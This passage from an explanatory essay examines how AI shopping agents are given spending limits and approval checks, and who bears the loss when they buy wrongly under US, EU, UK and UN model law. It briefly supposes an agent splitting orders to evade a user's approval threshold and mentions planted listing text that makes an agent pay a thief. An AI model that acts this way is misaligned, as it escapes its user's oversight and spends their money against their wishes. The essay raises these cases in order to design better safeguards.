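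Under the delegated payment specification, the shop's payment provider issues the token, so the shop needs a provider that supports the system. A Wallet token looks like a card number and works in an ordinary checkout, so in principle Wallet can be used at many more shops.

Wallet doesn't yet have a setting that would let a dot spend up to $200 without asking. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, with limits on amount, category or time period, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. The controls planned with Visa would include spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The Next Web reports that Visa would also tie each credential to a specific agent, which would make a stolen credential harder to use but wouldn't stop the authorized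 agent from making a mistaken purchase.

Other companies also keep a person involved in purchases. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) compares Wallet's security check to the one in Meta's Muse. Anthropic's Claude Duet, previewed in October, asks for approval before it buys online.

Link, Stripe's digital wallet, requires a biometric check for each purchase and doesn't accept a password instead. If the user disconnects an agent, any card numbers it has generated expire. Link also limits how much an agent can spend, and the amount may depend on the user's buying behaviour and the agent. Such a limit may help against fraud, but it isn't based on what a camera is worth to Ana.

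### Spending without approval at Walmart

Walmart lets the user choose between approval and a limit. It announced Agent Profiles on 21 October 2026 in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*. Each agent gets its own profile within the customer's Walmart account, so its purchases appear separately from the customer's own. UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for shopping via AI agents* reports that Walmart creates the profile when an agent first tries to buy something, and the customer must then authorise it and set its restrictions.

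The customer can require approval for every purchase or set a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, and can delete the profile at any time. Agents search for products and place orders through the Walmart Agent Gateway without seeing the customer's card details or full purchase history. For example, an agent could learn which milk the customer usually buys, but not what else they have bought.

It isn't clear whether a $200 limit applies to each order, each month or everything the agent ever buys. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* says the agent can spend up to the limit "without seeking approval each time", which sounds more like a running total. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that Walmart compared the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card. That also suggests a running total, since a card's limit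 applies to the whole balance, but Walmart may have meant only that the agent can use the customer's account.

Walmart's rules also forbid agents from going beyond the buyer's intent. The company can block an agent that breaks its rules, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. But Walmart sees only the order, so it can't tell whether the agent ordered the wrong flash. It would probably learn of the mistake only when the customer complained or returned it.

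### What a cap leaves open

A cap of $200 per order doesn't limit the number of orders, so an agent could place ten $200 orders and spend $2,000 of Ana's money without exceeding the cap. The table shows which of Ana's controls would stop four simpler errors.

| Error | Program that tracks her $200 budget everywhere | $200 cap per order at each shop | $200 cap on the total at each shop |
|---|---|---|---|
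| One camera for $230 | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| The same $110 camera twice from one shop ($220) | Stops the second | Allows both | Stops the second |
| A $170 camera from one shop and a $60 flash from another ($230) | Stops the second purchase | Allows both | Allows both |
| A $40 flash that doesn't fit | Allows it, unless it also checks compatibility | Allows it | Allows it |

If an agent buys regularly, its cap on total spending has to cover a set period. With a monthly cap of $200, the agent can spend at most $2,400 in a year, even if it malfunctions. If the count restarts on the first of the month, the agent can still spend $400 in two days, with $200 on the 31st and $200 on the 1st. Counting spending over the previous 30 days instead would prevent this.

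A monthly cap high enough for ordinary shopping may be too high for a single purchase. If Ana's household spends $150 a week on groceries, the agent needs about $650 a month, but a cap of that size would allow one mistaken order for $600. Adding a cap of $200 per order would block that purchase.

A per-order cap may also lead the agent to split its purchases. If Walmart applied its limit to each order and Ana required approval above $50, an agent could avoid waiting for her by splitting a $180 basket into four orders of $45. Nobody would have to program this, because a model whose large orders are held up may try smaller ones. Applying the limit to the combined total of each day's orders would remove the advantage.

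A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend, regardless of whether the purchase is a good one. The duplicate snowboard bought in Project Deal was within the market's rules, and a lower limit would have prevented it only by also blocking good purchases at the same price.

### Do people read what they approve?

Requiring approval for each purchase closes most of these gaps if the user reads the request. A fingerprint proves that Ana was there, but she may have approved the purchase without looking at the total. Link says its biometric requirement ensures that only a human can approve a purchase, which doesn't mean that the human has checked it.

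There is little direct evidence of how carefully people read these requests. ChatGPT Wallet is too new to have a useful record. Zhang and colleagues' finding about tiring questions suggests that frequent unnecessary requests might wear people out, but it can't show how often shoppers would approve a purchase without reading the request.

Skimming may be sensible for small purchases. Suppose Ana's agent places 100 orders a year and gets five wrong, each wrong order costs her $15, and checking an order properly takes $1 worth of attention. Checking them all would take $100 worth of attention and save at most $75. If a mistake on ten of those orders would cost $60 instead, and the error rate is the same, checking each of the ten takes $1 worth of attention and saves $3 on average. She should read those ten and might reasonably let the agent handle the rest within a cap.

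A user who has to approve every purchase may get used to tapping "approve" on 90 cheap orders and do the same for ten expensive ones. Asking only about expensive or unusual purchases should make each request stand out. Companies could test this by recording how often users reject a purchase and how often they return one they approved. If users who receive many requests reject few purchases but return many, they probably aren't reading the requests carefully.

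An approval screen helps users catch errors of price and quantity more than errors of fit. Wallet shows the items, the total and the card, so a careful user can spot a duplicate or an unexpected delivery charge. But Ana could read "flash, $40" carefully and still not know that the flash doesn't fit her camera. She would need a line such as "made for another brand", which the agent can add only if it has noticed the problem.

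### When the shop refuses the agent

An agent with money and permission still needs a seller that will accept its order. eBay has banned orders without human review since February 2026, and Delta and United Airlines don't allow agents to make purchases, according to Engadget.

Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026. The Straits Times reports that users saw a notice saying that unauthorised AI agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon argued that outside agents should operate openly and respect a retailer's decision about whether to take part, according to Digiday. Amazon said Meta had declined its request to be removed from Muse's shopping feature. It also raised concerns that Muse entered customers' accounts without authorisation and might capture their login details.

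Meta disputed the claims and said that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment details. That reply addresses the security concern but not whether a shop may refuse an agent its customer has chosen.

The same disagreement is behind Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. Amazon accused Perplexity of using its browser agent, Comet, to make purchases covertly on Amazon's marketplace. Perplexity replied publicly that an assistant acting with a customer's permission should have the same access as the customer. Ana's permission lets the agent spend her money, but it doesn't obviously oblige Amazon to deal with software it can't identify.

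Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other agents out. It promotes its own, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me, and an outside agent could bypass the sponsored products that Amazon shows visitors. The security concerns may still be valid, but a shop that worried only about security could admit agents that identify themselves and never handle passwords.

Walmart's gateway takes roughly that approach, though Walmart sets the terms of access. Digiday compares this to the way retailers sell advertising space. A connection to Muse was due to open on 24 November 2026, in time for the Black Friday sales. Walmart also has an advertising business to protect, and Digiday asks what will happen to its sponsored placements once Muse chooses the products.

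Some shops may block agents unintentionally. Help Net Security points out that many retailers have tuned their defences to stop automated checkout, and must now distinguish the bots they want from those they don't. OpenAI has asked sites to recognise Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests so that sites can verify their origin. Fraud systems may still flag a legitimate purchase and decline or cancel it.

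A cancelled order can do more than delay a purchase. If Ana's agent has bought the flash and the camera shop then rejects its payment, she faces the exposure problem even though both prices were fixed. If the agent treats the rejection as a temporary fault and orders from another shop, she may end up with two cameras when the first shop releases the order after a review. The agent should confirm that the first order has been cancelled before it places another.

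Blocking agents may also lead users to buy in less controlled ways. If a shop refuses agents that identify themselves, Ana can use one that works through her own browser, where she is already logged in and the shop has her card on file. The shop may mistake the agent's orders for hers, so limits set on an agent profile or in a payment token wouldn't apply. Unless the agent's own program checks the order, only her written instruction and any limit her bank has put on the card would restrain it.

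## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Suppose Ana's agent makes three bad purchases from online shops. It buys a $40 flash that is within her $200 limit but identical to one she already owns. It buys a $230 camera despite that limit. It also buys a $110 camera that the shop described as working but that has a broken shutter.

Ana can try to undo the contract with the shop, get the payment reversed, or claim against the company that supplied the agent. Her chances depend on the kind of mistake and on where she lives. No court appears to have decided whether a consumer must pay for something a language model agent bought against instructions, so the answer comes largely from laws written for simpler programs.

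### Does the order bind her?

In most of the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, lets software form contracts. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14*, lets two programs make a contract for their users even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. UETA's official comments treat such a program as a tool and generally hold whoever uses it responsible for what it does. The intention a contract needs comes from how people programmed and used the machine. Ana therefore can't get out of buying the second flash just because she never saw the order.

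UETA applies in 49 states and the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* by the US law firm Proskauer. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2021), warns that California's version exempts many more kinds of transaction. New York has its own statute, which doesn't mention electronic agents. Proskauer suggests courts there could turn to the federal E-SIGN Act, which recognises contracts made by software if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

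That condition gives Ana an argument against paying for the $230 camera. UETA's comments describe an electronic agent as working within the parameters of its programming, and her $200 limit was arguably one of them. But the shop couldn't see a limit she gave only to her agent. When the agent is human, US courts make the principal honour a deal if the principal's own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the agent was authorised to make it. If courts treat software the same way, Ana owes the shop $230.

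She would have a better case if she had registered the limit with the shop, as Walmart's customers can, and the shop had accepted the order anyway.

Proskauer points out that UETA's comments assume the people who program a tool and the people who use it want the same thing, but a developer might build an agent to favour a partner's shop. The firm doubts that this alone would free the user from a purchase, though a larger conflict of interest might.

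### When the order is a mistake

Section 10 of UETA, set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, lets a buyer cancel a purchase if they made a mistake while dealing with a seller's program, such as typing 10 instead of 1, and the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The buyer must tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller can't use its terms to remove this right.

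Proskauer thinks section 10 may be relevant when an agent misunderstands a request. It probably wouldn't help Ana much, because the right to cancel covers only a person's own mistakes, and the official comments exclude errors by an electronic agent. Another part of section 10 covers orders that change on their way to the seller. If both sides have agreed on a way to detect errors and only one follows it, that side can cancel if the other would have caught the error by following it too. But the shop received Ana's order for a second flash exactly as her agent sent it.

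That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. US courts may release a buyer from a contract made through a serious mistake if the buyer didn't bear the risk of the mistake and the seller caused it or had reason to know about it. They may also do so if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of a dog food with "101" in its name and an agent that orders 101 two-packs. A seller might well suspect a mistake. But an order for one $40 flash looks normal, so Ana would probably have to pay.

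The closest decided case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), involved much simpler programs. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the trader who had gained from them sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid. To decide whether the trader had known about the other side's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the trader's software, because it always did what he had programmed it to do. A language model's developer has no particular purchase in mind, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine.

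### The United Nations model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers AI systems whose output nobody can fully predict. The buyer and seller can agree on how to decide who is treated as having placed an order. If they haven't, it is the person who used the system to place orders, and an unexpected result doesn't change this by itself. According to UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the law, a court can identify that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Ana would probably be that person for her purchases, even though another company runs the software.

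An optional article makes an exception to this rule. The seller can't rely on an order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The exception doesn't cover Ana's second flash because the shop had no way of knowing that she already owned one. It covers the $230 camera only if the shop knew about her limit. The exception may apply less often as people learn what mistakes agents make, because buyers could then reasonably expect those mistakes. The buyer and seller can also agree not to apply the article, so a shop might exclude it in its terms where consumer law allows.

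A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) published on 1 September has no column for this Model Law, so it doesn't show whether any country has enacted it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another model law that should make it easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. Where a country enacts the Model Law, consumer protection law still applies, and the user keeps any claim they have against the agent's provider.

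### Can she get the payment back?

US law limits what a customer can lose to unauthorised payments, but a bad purchase isn't necessarily an unauthorised one. Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and bank transfers, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer makes without actual authority and that brings the customer no benefit (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021).

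According to BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a copy of the regulation, if a customer gives someone the means of access to an account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) includes cards and codes in its definition of means of access. Under the regulation's official commentary, the transfers don't count as unauthorised even when the person spends more than the customer allowed, so the $200 limit doesn't help Ana here.

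The rule refers to a "person", which means a human or an organisation. A court might treat the agent as Ana's tool, in which case she made the payment herself. Or it might treat the provider as a person she gave access to. She would probably lose either way, unless she had already told her bank to stop the agent's payments.

Fraud can change who bears the loss. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a customer who is tricked into revealing account details hasn't given the fraudster access under the exclusion. If Ana typed her card number into a fake shopping agent, she would have a strong claim. Her claim is less clear if the agent is genuine but text planted in a listing makes it pay a thief, because she gave the agent access willingly and the thief deceived only the software.

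Some agent providers may have duties of their own under Regulation E. The CFPB counts a company as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. A provider that issues its own payment cards might meet that test, while one that only passes on a number from a card network might not.

Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, a cardholder let a business associate charge up to $500, and the associate charged about $5,300. The court held the cardholder responsible for the charges. Another court could apply the same reasoning to an AI agent that exceeded a user's $200 limit.

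Card networks have their own dispute rules that let a bank take a payment back from a shop, usually for reasons such as fraud, goods that never arrive or goods that don't match their description. So Ana has a good case over the broken camera but a poor one over the flash, because the shop sent exactly the flash her agent ordered. When Visa announced its programme for agent payments in April 2025, it said that information from agents would help it manage disputes, which isn't a promise to refund a bad choice. A signed mandate could help Ana if it set a maximum of $200 and the shop charged $230, but a record that she approved the $230 would help the shop.

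### Sending it back in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive and the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a consumer who buys goods online from a business can usually cancel the purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so the buyer often doesn't need to prove a mistake. The shop must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery. The buyer normally pays the return postage, and the shop can reduce the refund if the buyer has used the goods more than necessary to inspect them.

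If Ana lived in Ireland, she could return the second flash and lose only about €8 in postage. She could also return the camera that went over her limit. US federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so an American buyer depends mostly on the shop's policy.

The right has exceptions, and several of them affect things that agents are likely to buy.

| What the agent buys | Can the user withdraw within 14 days? |
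|---|---|
| Ordinary goods from an online shop | Yes |
| Ordinary goods from a business in an online auction | Yes |
| Goods from a private seller | No |
| Goods at an auctioneer's sale that bidders can attend in person | No |
| Goods made to the buyer's own specifications | No |
| Food that spoils quickly | No |
| A flight, or a hotel room for fixed dates | No |

The directive's exclusion for "public auctions" covers only those that consumers can attend in person. Its preamble says that auctions on online platforms don't count as public auctions. An agent can take this into account by bidding more for a flash that Ana can send back.

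For standing orders, the withdrawal deadline depends on the contract. If Ana signs one contract for regular deliveries of coffee over a set period, the 14 days run from the first delivery, so her right to withdraw will have expired by the time she has built up too much coffee. If each reorder is a separate contract, she gets a new 14 days each time. Since 19 June 2026, EU businesses that sell through a website or app have also had to let consumers withdraw there, so an agent might be able to cancel as easily as it ordered.

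If a shop doesn't tell the buyer about the right to withdraw, the buyer gets up to 12 extra months to use it. It is unclear whether a shop meets this duty by telling only the agent if the agent never passes the information on. It is also unclear whether an agent's click can satisfy the EU rule on order buttons, which German judges applied strictly to Amazon's Dash button. If it can't, the order doesn't bind the consumer. The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for lawmakers, published model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. They may influence later legislation but have no legal force.

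Ana has stronger rights than withdrawal for the camera with the broken shutter. In the EU, a business is responsible for at least two years if goods weren't as described on delivery, though it can usually try a repair or replacement before it has to give a refund. In the UK, the buyer has 30 days to reject such goods and get a full refund. If the price was more than £100 and the buyer paid by credit card, the card company may be liable too.

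Private sellers have fewer duties, but in both the UK and the United States their goods must generally match the description. These duties help Ana only if the seller was at fault. If the listing said "for parts only" and her agent overlooked it, she has no claim for misdescription.

### What providers promise

If Ana can't recover the money from the shop or her bank, she can still try the agent's provider. Proskauer found that the terms of early AI agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the fees the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The terms also offered the service "as is", so Ana would have to show that OpenAI had failed in some duty to her before she could recover anything.

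US courts sometimes refuse to enforce hidden or grossly unfair terms, and consumer law may override others. The EU's new product liability rules will cover software placed on the market after 8 December 2026. But they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they won't cover money wasted on a second flash.

Providers may offer better terms as they compete for users. Proskauer notes that in 2023 major AI companies began to protect customers against copyright claims over their systems' output. A promise to refund purchases that exceed a clear spending limit would be easier to define than that protection.

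### Who should pay?

The case for leaving the loss with the user is that the user chose the agent, wrote its instructions and benefits when it buys well. Sellers also need to be able to rely on the orders they receive. UNCITRAL starts from this position for businesses that use automated systems in trade. The argument is less convincing for consumers, who can't inspect or repair the model.

If a provider has to refund the losses its agent causes, it has a financial reason to prevent them. Suppose an agent buys a duplicate in one purchase out of 100, at an average loss of $40, or 40 cents per purchase overall. The provider would save money by preventing those duplicates for anything less than 40 cents per purchase. If it doesn't have to give refunds, it has to worry only about losing customers, and in Project Deal, people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that it was getting them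 worse prices.

If providers paid for every unwanted purchase, users would have less reason to give careful instructions, and providers would raise their fees. A narrower rule could make providers pay only when an agent departed from a clear instruction. It would cover the $230 camera, but probably not the duplicate snowboard, since nobody had told the agent not to buy a second one.

Shops should pay when they misdescribe goods, and there is a good case for making them pay when they ignore a limit they have on file. UETA's right to cancel already gives them a reason to add a confirmation screen. But a shop can't tell that Ana already owns a flash she bought elsewhere. If shops had to pay for mistakes they can't detect, they would have a good reason to refuse all orders from agents.

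A payment company can spread small losses over millions of customers, and it can block a charge above a cap. It would be reasonable to make it pay when it lets through a charge that breaks a cap it promised to enforce. It can't prevent duplicate or incompatible purchases, so making it refund those would mainly raise fees for shops and cardholders.

Any rule based on fault needs evidence of whether Ana gave a poor instruction or the agent misread a good one. The agent's log might show which happened, but the provider usually holds it. UNCITRAL's drafters considered requiring businesses to disclose information about their systems but left the matter to other laws. One solution would be to make the provider pay unless it produces a log showing that the agent followed the instruction.

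Courts may take years to settle these questions. Amazon's case against Perplexity is about whether an agent may use an online shop, not who pays for its mistakes. A $40 flash is rarely worth a lawsuit, and many US companies' terms require private arbitration, which sets no precedent.
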